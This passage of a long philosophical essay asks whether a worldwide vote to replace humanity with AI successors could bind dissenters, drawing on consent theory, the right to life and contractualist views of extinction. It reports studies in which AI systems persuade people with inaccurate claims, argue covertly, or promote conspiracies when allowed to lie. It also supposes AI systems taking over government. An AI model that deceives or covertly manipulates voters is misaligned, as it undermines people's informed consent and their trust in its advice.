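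A voter would want to know whether the successors will have experiences, what will happen to her, and whether anyone can enforce the terms. Nobody can currently tell her for certain whether the successors will have experiences. She can still consent to the risk that they won't, as patients in drug trials consent to risks, if she knows about it. If a company knows the question is open but assures her that its machines are conscious, it has deceived her and cannot rely on her consent. If everyone has made the same honest mistake, her consent is less clearly void. But a patient who learns of such a mistake can leave the trial, whereas nobody would be left to withdraw after a completed replacement.

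Using an AI system to predict what each person would say if she were competent and fully informed does not get round both conditions, because a prediction of consent is not consent. Waiving a claim is an act, and a prediction that a woman would sign a contract does not oblige her to keep it. The same objection applies to predicted answers for infants and the dead. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that AI summaries of public opinion can help people understand one another and reconsider their own views, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

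### Voting with an AI adviser

Voters would surely discuss the proposal with AI systems, and there is now quite good evidence on how easily those systems change people's minds. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. This kind of persuasion does not invalidate consent, because a person convinced by a good argument is as free as she was before.

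*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

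| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI, review their own earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. When they tried again, they did not do significantly better. The AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the AI increased donations to a children's charity by 21 pence on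 average, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased them by 7 pence.

Two other findings matter more for consent than the AI's lead. Opinion moved further in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims had about the same effect as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving them false information. A reason is little use to a voter who cannot tell whether it is true, so many of these conversations fell between persuasion and manipulation in Simon's sense, even if nobody meant to deceive.

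Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. This is likely to be an overestimate for replacement, because opinions about the end of humanity are probably firmer than opinions about British policy. But if the same share of the 600 million dissenters switched, support would rise from 90% to nearly 95%. About 310 million people would still vote no, so the proposal would still fail under a unanimity rule. AI persuasion is therefore a much greater danger to a supermajority rule, where a few percentage points can decide the result.

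The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. A vote held straight after a campaign could commit people forever to an opinion that many of them would not hold a year later. Holding two votes at least a year apart would be a simple precaution.

A field experiment from November 2026 is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation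 moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. In the same month, Karthik Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world.

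This reassurance only partly applies to a vote on replacement. People seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but they would often discuss a vote on humanity's future, and many would ask directly how they should vote. So they would be choosing the kind of conversation that had the large effect.

Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people an AI intended to persuade them weakened its effect by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested, while just labelling it as an AI did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a brief intervention offers some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of people who believed in conspiracy theories, an explicit warning did not detectably weaken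 the AI's effect.

The instructions given to the AI seem to matter more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but instructing them to say only what was accurate made their case for the conspiracy far less persuasive. So before a vote on replacement, it would matter a great deal who wrote the AI advisers' instructions and whether anyone outside the company could check them.

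An AI system that advised voters on handover, or the company that owned it, could have a conflict of interest even if the advice was accurate. Many legal systems treat a will with suspicion for this reason if the person who drafted it also inherits under it, even when everything he told the testator was true. Dissenters could fairly ask for human advisers as well, or for AI systems that argued each side, though a voter might then follow whichever side made more claims.

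Manipulation invalidates a yes vote, but a manipulated no vote still withholds consent. If an AI lies to a woman to influence her vote, she therefore keeps her claims whether the lie leads her to vote yes or no. Supporters could fairly demand that she hear the truth and vote again, but until she freely says yes, the others owe her what they owed her before.

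## The right to life as a limit on majority decisions

In replacement by killing, what the others owe a dissenter is to leave her alive. On the simplest argument in her favour, the vote changes nothing:

1. Each person has a claim against everyone else that they not kill her.
2. Only she can waive this claim, and a dissenter has not done so.
3. A majority has no power over her claim that its members lack.
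4. No member acting alone can cancel her claim.
5. So a majority cannot cancel it by voting, and anyone who kills her after the vote wrongs her as much as if there had been no vote.

The first premise has disputed exceptions, such as self-defence, war and punishment, but a woman who has only voted "no" has attacked nobody and committed no crime. The third premise is harder to accept, because groups often have powers that none of their members has. A state can tax people, send a burglar to prison or run a railway across a farmer's field, but your neighbour can't. If the third premise holds for every kind of claim, nearly every government on Earth is acting wrongly, and a defender who restricts it to lives has to explain what is special about them.

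### Locke, Nozick and Dworkin

John Locke argued in section 135 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that a legislature has only the power that people pooled when they formed the society, and that "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". He thought nobody has an arbitrary power to destroy their own life or anyone else's, so nobody could have given the legislature that power. Locke still allowed a government to risk or take lives to protect the society. A sergeant may order a soldier up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may condemn him to death for deserting, because an army that disobeys cannot protect everyone else. But this power extends only as far as that purpose requires, and replacing humanity by killing people would protect nobody in the society.

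Locke's version of the right to life is stronger than most dissenters need. He denied that people may destroy themselves, so the 5.4 billion yes voters could not waive their own right to life, and the killing would be wrong even after a unanimous vote. He derived this from a law of nature, which he took to be the will of God and which aimed at the preservation of mankind. Many people now think that a person may end her own life. If they are right, a dissenter could in principle have given her society the power to end it, and it matters whether she did. Locke readily inferred such consent. He wrote that a government may tax a man only with his own consent, then explained that this meant the consent of the majority. If the majority's consent also counted as the dissenter's own when her life was at stake, her right to life would not protect her from the vote.

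Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts from individuals and holds that "there are things no person or group may do to them". He treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit how anyone may pursue any goal, however good. If a mob will murder five people unless the sheriff hangs an innocent man, the goal of minimising murders favours the hanging, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick argued for these rights in his third chapter, and the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) corrects the common impression that he simply assumed them. A person may sensibly put up with the dentist now to avoid toothache later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But a society contains only separate people, each with one life, so a dissenter killed for the sake of better minds gets nothing in return.

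Nozick applies the third premise to every kind of claim, so he rejects taxes for almost anything beyond protecting people's rights. Most readers think that goes too far. But he lets people waive their rights, so unlike Locke, he could accept a yes vote as permission.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin calls rights "political trumps held by individuals". Someone has a right when a benefit to the community is not a good enough reason to impose a certain loss on her. This argument does not need a general rule about what groups can do. A railway may be built for the general good, but a few interests are too important to sacrifice for it. Dworkin also worried about which preferences a government counts when it adds them up. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about what happens to others. A man who votes for replacement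 because he is ready to make way for better minds is expressing a personal preference about his own death. But his vote also counts towards killing his neighbour, and his preference about her death is external.

Dworkin's version suits dissenters who accept that a majority may tax them or take land for railways. A farmer who loses a field can gain enough from later decisions to make up for her loss, as in the usual defence of the Kaldor-Hicks test, but someone the state has killed cannot. The third premise is therefore plausible for killing, even if it is false for taking land.

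### Who decides what rights people have

Suppose the majority agrees that people have a right to life but thinks it gives way when enough is at stake for others. The dissenters disagree, and it is not obvious why their opinion should prevail. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) bases a defence of legislatures on disagreements of this kind. He imagines a society whose members care about rights, and may even have a written bill of rights, but disagree in good faith about what those rights require, for example on abortion or hate speech. He argues that a rule letting the majority's decision stand unless it violates a right does not help when people disagree about whether it does. They need a procedure for settling the matter, and majority voting gives each of them the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else.

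Waldron objects to letting judges strike down laws. Courts also decide by majority vote, since five judges on the United States Supreme Court can outvote four, and nobody elected those judges. Waldron accepts that majorities make mistakes about rights. He thinks a citizen can consistently believe that a law is unjust and that it should stand because a fair procedure produced it. Supporters of replacement could ask the dissenters to take the same attitude.

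Dissenters can reply with Waldron's own account of tyranny. He distinguishes the *decisional minority*, who lost the vote, from the *topical minority*, whose rights the vote was about. Losing a vote is not oppression, but he thinks there is reason to worry when the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. They coincide less often than people suppose, since many men, for example, support abortion rights and many women oppose them. In a vote on replacement by killing, they coincide almost perfectly. Those who voted yes would be giving up their lives willingly, while those who voted no would be killed against their will. Dissenters could therefore answer supporters who might say that a plan to kill everyone singles out no minority.

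Waldron also ties the need for a vote to the need for common action. A society can leave the meaning of *Hamlet* unsettled, but it must settle whether anyone may kill dissenters. A rule against killing them lets both sides keep arguing and leaves supporters free to do as they choose with their own lives. Supporters could correctly object that this rule is the dissenters' answer, but it is the only one of the two answers that leaves the losing side able to take part in the next vote.

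The case of a sincere majority remains hard. Dworkin held that a majority decision has no legitimacy unless each voter can be sure that the others regard him with equal concern and respect. If terrorists vote on a hostage's fate, giving him a ballot does not make their decision legitimate. Waldron answers that no society has ever met this condition if it requires people to hold the correct view of one another's rights, but that many do if it requires them to take those rights seriously and try honestly to work out what they are. Five billion people who had thought hard about the dissenters' rights, and reluctantly decided that the successors mattered more, might meet this second version. Their sincerity would distinguish them from the terrorists, but they would still be killing the dissenters.

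### When a majority loses its authority

Christiano agrees with Waldron that people who disagree about justice should have an equal say. But in his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) he argues that the reason for giving them an equal say also limits what they may decide. That reason is public equality, the principle that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Public equality requires democracy, certain liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and association, and a minimum income. A democratic decision has authority because it publicly treats people as equals. If an assembly knowingly violates the core of those rights, its decision no longer publicly treats people as equals, and nobody has a duty to obey it.

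Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, distinguishes this kind of limit from an ordinary objection. An ordinary objection is *countervailing*, meaning that people weigh it against the authority of the vote, while Christiano's limit is *undercutting*, meaning that it removes that authority. Christiano's example is a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He thinks this law clearly has no authority, although if every democratic decision carried some weight, that weight might well exceed such a small loss. If a majority has no authority to take away a citizen's vote even briefly, it would be strange if it had the authority to kill her, which would also take away all her later votes. Only the offending law loses its authority, so a world parliament that ordered the killing could still make valid traffic rules.

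The argument is most convincing when the majority proposes to kill only some people. If everyone is to die, supporters can say that they are treating everyone alike. Nearly everyone must also be able to recognise public equality, and that agreement might no longer exist if nine tenths of adults favoured the plan. Christiano's wider theory helps a dissenter somewhat, because he thinks equal votes are most clearly just where people have roughly equal stakes. Stakes are unequal if one group wants to give up its lives and the other wants to keep them. Even so, a dissenter facing a plan to kill everyone does better to rely on her right to life than on equality.

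Ten objects that Christiano's limits on majority decisions include a minimum income and a minimum standard of outcomes for groups that nearly always lose, so Christiano has trouble explaining why they don't include other serious injustices too. This is a real difficulty in a dispute over education, for example, but any plausible list of limits would rule out killing.

### What states have agreed never to do

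International law already contains a limit of this kind. Article 6 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, gives every human being an inherent right to life and forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". Article 4 allows governments to suspend some other rights in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", as far as the situation strictly requires. It does not let them suspend the right to life. The other protections that hold even in an emergency are:

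- the bans on torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent
- the bans on slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the ban on punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The rights to vote and to found a family are not on the list. Article 5 rules out reading anything in the Covenant as a right to destroy the rights it recognises. That includes Article 1, which gives all peoples a right of self-determination and which supporters might appeal to.

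The meaning of "arbitrarily" matters because Article 6 itself allows the death penalty for the most serious crimes, after a final judgment by a competent court. The Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen experts that oversees the treaty, interpreted the word in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The Committee holds that a killing can be legal under a country's own law and still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. Passing a statute after the world vote would therefore not be enough to satisfy Article 6. Deliberate killing is permissible only if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, which rules out killing people to make room for better lives. Any killing based on discrimination, including discrimination by political opinion, is also arbitrary. The Committee also counts foreseeable and preventable deaths caused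 by omission, so a government could not comply by giving the farmland to successors and leaving the dissenters to starve.

The Committee is cautious even about people who want to die. It asks states to prevent suicides. If they allow assisted dying for adults in severe suffering, it asks them to make sure that the patient's decision is free, informed, explicit and unambiguous. This guidance doesn't clearly permit anyone to kill healthy volunteers, so in practice the law may be closer to Locke than to Nozick.

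The Covenant is a treaty that governments wrote and could amend, and the Committee's interpretations are influential but do not bind them. The Covenant is good evidence that states with very different politics could agree to forbid arbitrary killing even in a national emergency. It cannot prove that the moral right has no exceptions, and a supporter of replacement could fairly say that nobody in 1966 was thinking about trillions of artificial minds.

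### Any number of better lives

Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". That people have separate lives may show that nobody should kill one person merely because two others would benefit. That nobody may do so however much is at stake is a further claim. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Dworkin also allowed that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe.

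*Threshold deontology* makes this exception part of the theory. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists think killing an innocent person is always wrong, while threshold deontologists think the results can justify it when enough is at stake. If the threshold is a million lives for each person killed, someone may kill one person to save two million people but not to save a thousand. Nobody has found a principled way to choose the number, and wherever it is set, adding one more person in danger can make a murder permissible. Defenders reply that many sensible distinctions lack a precise boundary. Most people would still find the view easier to accept than letting everyone on Earth die to avoid killing one person, or killing one person whenever it would save two.

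Under any such theory, whether the dissenters' right to life can be overridden depends on how many digital minds could exist only if the dissenters died. Successors could live elsewhere while the dissenters stayed on Earth, and would lose only the resources that the dissenters used. The dissenters would lose their protection if every possible digital mind counted. Bostrom estimates that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, which is about 13 quadrillion for each of the 600 million dissenters and above any plausible threshold.

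As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of minds is proportional to the energy available, and that living dissenters keep all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That sunlight is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

| Situation | Extra digital minds for each dissenter killed |
|---|---|
| No successors can exist unless the dissenters die | 13 quadrillion |
| All the successors depend on the Sun | 6 million |
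| The same number of successors live around 100 billion similar stars | 0.00006 |

Killing the dissenters gains almost nothing if successors will spread across the galaxy. But if the successors will all depend on the Sun, killing the dissenters gains six million lives per death, which is above the threshold in the example, so the dissenters need a different reply.

They can argue that lives nobody creates don't count towards the threshold. People who accept an exception to the ban on killing usually have in mind a case where many people will die unless someone kills one, whereas minds that nobody creates do not die. Suppose a hospital could kill a rich patient and spend his money on fertility treatment that would lead to the birth of two million happy children. Many people who would reluctantly kill one person to save two million would still call this murder. Intuitions about such large numbers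 are unreliable, but that is a reason to distrust both judgments and hardly supports killing the patient.

A threshold deontologist who accepts Shiller's principle can still deny that reasons to create possible lives could ever justify killing. Christiano's theory supports this position because, as Ten explains, it compares people's interests in pairs and doesn't let the smaller interests of many add up to outweigh the greater interest of one. A dissenter would lose her life, while a mind that might never exist has no life to lose, so no number of possible lives would justify killing her. People who think outcomes should always decide will reject this view, and calculating outcomes won't settle the disagreement.

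If a trillion digital minds already existed and would die for lack of electricity unless humans gave up their own supply, the deaths of those minds would count in the same way as human deaths. But a ruthless developer could then easily justify killing people by creating more minds than the power supply could support and pointing to their approaching deaths. He would be like the surgeon who poisons a patient to obtain her consent, except that the minds he had endangered would be innocent. It would be far better to stop him before he created them.

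Nozick noticed another possible exception. In *Constraints and Animals*, he examines the view that people may sacrifice an animal for a greater total benefit but may never sacrifice a person this way. If moral status comes in levels, he asks, why assume that humans occupy the highest? It might be permissible to sacrifice humans for the sake of higher beings, even though humans could not sacrifice one another. Supporters of replacement might argue that the successors are such beings. But a brilliant human has no stronger right to life than an ordinary one, which suggests that extra intelligence stops mattering once someone has the capacities that make her a person. Anyone who thinks it starts to matter again at some much higher level would have to explain why.

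Threshold deontology does not show that the vote binds anyone. If the successors' lives were valuable enough to justify killing the 600 million dissenters, they would presumably also justify killing people after a vote that went nine to one against replacement. The 5.4 billion votes for replacement would matter only as waivers of those voters' own right to life.

### A veto over one death

A dissenter's right to life allows her to veto her own killing. It gives her no say over what other people do with their lives, and no right to have humanity continue forever. A unanimity rule would give her much more power, because one dissenter among six billion adults could block the plan for everyone.

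| Plan | Her right to life | A unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters kill everyone, including her | Forbids them to kill her | Blocks the whole plan |
| Supporters end their own lives and leave her alone | Forbids nothing | Blocks the whole plan |
| Everyone else freely stops having children | Forbids nothing | Blocks the whole plan |
| AI systems take over government and keep her safe | Forbids nothing | Blocks the whole plan |

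Several objections to unanimity therefore don't apply to the right to life. A holdout can demand a trillion dollars only for consenting to her own death, and the supporters can go ahead without her. Someone who ticks "no" by mistake prevents only her own killing. Children and adults who cannot understand the ballot have the same protection, and newborns acquire it without a new vote.

The two kinds of veto become more alike when a plan requires the dissenters' deaths. If supporters want to clear the whole planet, one woman who refuses to die is in their way. A homeowner who refuses to sell can force a motorway to curve around her house, but the road still gets built. Supporters would have to leave much more room for 600 million dissenters, who would need food, water and somewhere to live. The right to life would require supporters to change any part of the plan that could succeed only by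 killing dissenters, but it would not prevent them from carrying out the rest.

The right to life protects a person only while she is alive. If the dissenters freely chose to have no children, or could not have any, the last of them might die of natural causes about a century later, and humanity would end without anyone having violated that right. Forcibly preventing them from having children would be a serious wrong, but it would violate a different right.

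## What dissenters lose when nobody is killed

Suppose the vote to replace humanity passes, people freely stop having children, and the last human dies in her sleep at ninety-four in a hospital run well by humanity's AI successors. A dissenter who saw this coming decades earlier would still think she was losing something, but it is hard to say what she would be losing or whether anyone owes it to her.

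Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of there being no more people. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, only the process can be bad, so nothing bad has happened if nobody suffers or dies early and everyone who is childless chose to be. On *further-loss views*, the state that follows can be bad too, for example because nobody will finish the sciences or live the happy lives people could have lived. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

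Sidgwick's kind of further-loss view counts against the dissenter once artificial minds are possible. If the loss consists of happy lives, digital people can supply them, and Torres cites estimates that the universe has room for at least 10⁵⁸ such people. The dissenter needs to identify a loss that happier successors would not make up for.

### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives weight to each person's own objections. On this view, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The test compares the strongest objection any one person has to a principle permitting the act with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Each objection must be one individual's, so small complaints do not add up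 to defeat a large one, as in Christiano's theory. It must also concern what the principle does to somebody, so a loss of value in the world as a whole does not count as an objection.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
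3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological traumas.

She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons. The first fails because an objection needs someone to bear the burden, and a child who is never created bears nothing. She adds that existence makes it possible to have interests but is not itself an interest. The second conflicts with Scanlon's restriction on impersonal value. A universe with physics and string quartets may be better than one without them, but that alone doesn't give anyone a complaint. If the thought of losing them would make a living person miserable, that misery belongs under the fourth reason.

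Nobody in the example dies early or in pain, so the only harm left to consider is psychological trauma. Torres quotes Finneron-Burns's conclusion that extinction would not be wrong if the principle allowing it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". A unanimous and well-informed vote might meet that condition, but a vote with 600 million dissenters does not, because they never agreed to the distress.

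Dissenters' objections still have to be compared with other people's. Consider a principle that lets people remain childless even if humanity ends as a result. A dissenter can object that it will fill her later years with despair. But the alternative principle would require some people to have children they don't want, and a woman facing a compulsory pregnancy has a stronger objection. The dissenter's objection would therefore fail even if only one woman faced this. Because objections are compared person by person, 5.4 billion people with a mild preference for a quieter planet could not outweigh the dissenter just by being more numerous.

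Excluding possible people also removes the supporters' best argument, Shiller's appeal to excellent future lives. If unborn humans have no standing to object to extinction, uncreated digital minds have none to object to humanity's survival. A contractualist could then count only what the supporters themselves would lose if humanity survived, which is probably not very much.

### The claims of possible people and the dead

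Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists can recognize claims held by possible people. They start from a late paper by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. A couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy choose an outcome that is not good for that child over one that would have been. Beard and Kaczmarek think this can count as failing to take the child's interests into account, even though it leaves nobody worse off. They add that someone created to live in unrelieved misery would surely have a complaint, so it would be odd if the quality of a possible life could never count.

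One worry is that almost everything people do affects who comes to exist, so some possible person could object to almost any principle. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims may be weaker than those of existing people, so a small benefit to someone alive could take priority over a huge one to someone who might never exist. They don't think their argument forces contractualists to agree.

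Even if contractualists did agree, the dissenter would gain little. A possible child's weaker claim to exist is unlikely to defeat a woman's objection to compulsory pregnancy, and possible digital minds would have the same kind of claim. If Shiller is right that their lives would be much better than human ones, each would have more to gain from existing than a possible human child.

*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, by Kaczmarek and Beard, argues that extinction would wrong people who have already lived. Earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile. On this view, even a unanimous vote would not be enough to justify ending humanity, which is a stronger conclusion than most dissenters need.

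This argument has some merit, but it is unclear how much the living owe the dead. A soldier who died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom has already helped several of them, so his sacrifice was not wasted, and it doesn't obviously require people to keep producing new generations forever. The argument is more persuasive for people who suffered to keep something going indefinitely, such as a faith they wanted their descendants to practise. Yet most people think those descendants are free to leave the faith if they stop believing. Descendants may likewise owe their ancestors some gratitude and hesitation without being obliged to have children.

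### Scheffler's world without births

Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives the best account of what the dissenter herself would lose. He uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine living to a normal age while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to this just because they would not be there to see it.

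Part of the horror is that the asteroid kills everyone they love. To remove this, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early. He conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many things they do, see less reason to do them and stop caring about them. For example, a cure for cancer may take generations to find and is valuable mainly because of the many people it would help. Novelists write for readers, and people who keep up a tradition or build an institution usually want it to outlast them. More tentatively, Scheffler suggests that even reading for pleasure or eating a good meal might lose some of its appeal. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever, and friendship to remain important.

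Everyone alive today will die fairly soon, and no government treats this as a crisis. Scheffler's infertile world differs only in that nobody is born to replace them. He concludes that if people would find that catastrophic, then in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

People might dread being the last generation for a selfish reason, that nobody would be left to nurse them. Scheffler imagines giving them "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" and finds it incredible that they would then face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths. This casts some doubt on Shiller's hope that the last humans need not despair. Scheffler also doubts that people would be fine if they had always known they were the last generation, because they might never acquire the confidence that people who found out later would lose.

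All of this is conjecture about how people would react, as Scheffler admits. In James's novel, people become infertile against their will, whereas in the world vote 5.4 billion people would have chosen replacement, and many of them might find a purpose in bringing up the successors. The despair could therefore fall mainly on dissenters. It would also depend on timing. People already know that humanity will end one day, and this rarely troubles them. If the last births were five centuries away, a dissenter alive today might lose very little of what Scheffler describes.

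The loss would then fall on people who had no vote. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour a quicker end, so those generations may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

If humans handed power to AI but did not die out, a dissenter would keep most of what she would lose through extinction, because people would still be alive after her death. A novelist, for example, would still have human readers. Someone who had spent thirty years trying to improve her country's constitution would have a stronger complaint, because humans would no longer govern the country.

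### Whether artificial successors could take our place

Scheffler briefly considers a case in which humans die out just as a new species of nonhuman persons appears. He thinks the new species' arrival might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but probably not as good as human survival. People want to feel that they would still have a place in the future if they could somehow see it, and that it would be "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

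In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts that people's lives have more meaning if others come after them, but he thinks those others need only be human-like, in that they perceive the world much as humans do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. If they were also less vulnerable to disease, they would be more likely to last, so they might sustain the meaning of present lives better than biological children could. Danaher thinks this gives people who want more meaningful lives a reason to create artificial offspring, though he says competing moral obligations might outweigh it.

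His argument supports creating successors better than it supports ending births. If the aim is to make it more likely that someone carries on, having both human and artificial descendants is safer than having only one kind.

How well the successors could take the place of future humans also depends on what a person cares about. A mathematician might be delighted to have them use her theorem, but a cancer researcher's cure would be useless to successors who cannot get cancer. A priest might believe that no machine can receive the sacraments, even one that takes good care of his church.

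Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two ways of deciding whether strange descendants count as human survival. Someone who wants to conserve what exists will look for minds and bodies like ours. Someone who cares mainly about the values that guide the future could accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for the right reasons. Under the second approach, minds that had lived and argued with humans for generations might qualify even if a product rushed out by one company would not.

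Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks why the "us" in warnings that AI may kill us all could not include superintelligent AI systems. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, observes that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without agreeing on what it means. The meaning is worth settling, but a dissenter who is attached to people will still lose them under a broader definition.

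False reassurance would not help either. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people believe, wrongly, that others will live after them. He thinks they would not see taking it as a way to restore the value of their activities. A dissenter who cares whether anyone will enjoy her music may feel better if a company persuades her that its unconscious machines will, but she has lost just as much.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) recommend artificial heirs in case climate change or incurable viruses bring humanity to the brink of extinction. They want these heirs to be at least conscious or rational, so that some of humanity's value survives. Many dissenters could accept that as a last resort, but it is less consoling when the people offering the heirs are also choosing to end humanity.

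### Whether humanity has value of its own

The loss described so far depends on how living people feel, but Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it into the future. This is different from wanting as many happy people as possible. Frick defends the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. In support, he cites the philosopher John Broome's observation that people judging a road safety scheme count the lives it will save but ignore the descendants the survivors will have. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that people ignore those descendants only because they know so little about how the descendants' lives will go.

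On Frick's view, a small human community could be enough. That suits a dissenter who doesn't mind if AI replaces most people, as long as some humans remain.

James Lenman (2002) doubts that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, whether humanity ends sooner or later. He thinks people simply want successors who will remember them and value what they did. He regards this local, personal concern as a good part of an ethical life, though it can give way when the children who would be born would foreseeably suffer.

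If Frick is right, even a unanimous vote for replacement could be a mistake about what is worth keeping. On Lenman's view, the reason to continue humanity depends on people wanting successors, so it could disappear if everyone stopped wanting them. Lenman's view more easily explains why it matters that some people dissent. Frick's is closer to what many dissenters believe, since they think the majority is wrong and would resent being told that they are merely attached to something.

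Neither view gives a dissenter a veto. Suppose a town council decides to pull down a medieval church. A resident who protests may be right about its value, and the councillors may be acting badly, but appreciating the church does not make it hers. She still has a good argument to put to the other voters.

### An interest that can lose

A right that humanity continue would have to be a claim against people able to have children, who would owe it to the dissenter to have some. That is hard to believe, however much she stands to lose. Similarly, a man whose wife leaves him may find that his life has lost its point, but she did not owe it to him to stay.

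A dissenter also seems to have no claim to compensation, because people who decide against children take nothing that belongs to her. Even if the majority chose to pay her, the money would not restore the future readers or patients her work had lost. Better terms would help her more. A later date for the last births would give people time to finish what they had started, and public support for anyone who still wanted children would make the end of humanity less likely.

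A dissenter has an interest in humanity's continuing, but a majority can outvote it. This interest deserves more weight than most interests that lose elections, because so many of her other interests may depend on it. That is a reason to set a high voting threshold for worldwide decisions, such as how much land and public money to give the AI successors, but not to let her forbid other people's private decisions about children.

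A 55-year-old cancer researcher who never wanted children might vote no because she wants humanity to continue. If supporters stop having children but dissenters don't, she loses little of what she voted for. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to survive. Even 40,000 is only one in every 15,000 dissenters.

But if all 600 million dissenters are like her, humanity ends even though a tenth of all adults voted against replacing it, because each of them hoped that somebody else would raise the children. Her position isn't hypocritical, since a person can want a fire brigade without wanting to be a firefighter. She could offer to pay for other people's childcare, but if nobody takes up the offer, she can hardly accuse the others of failing in a duty that she would not accept herself.

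Now suppose that some of her neighbours do want children, and the authorities sterilise them. Her research loses its future patients, just as it did when the neighbours freely chose not to have children. The sterilisation case is much worse because of what the authorities did to the neighbours, since her own loss is the same in both cases.

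## The freedom to have children when replacement works by ending births

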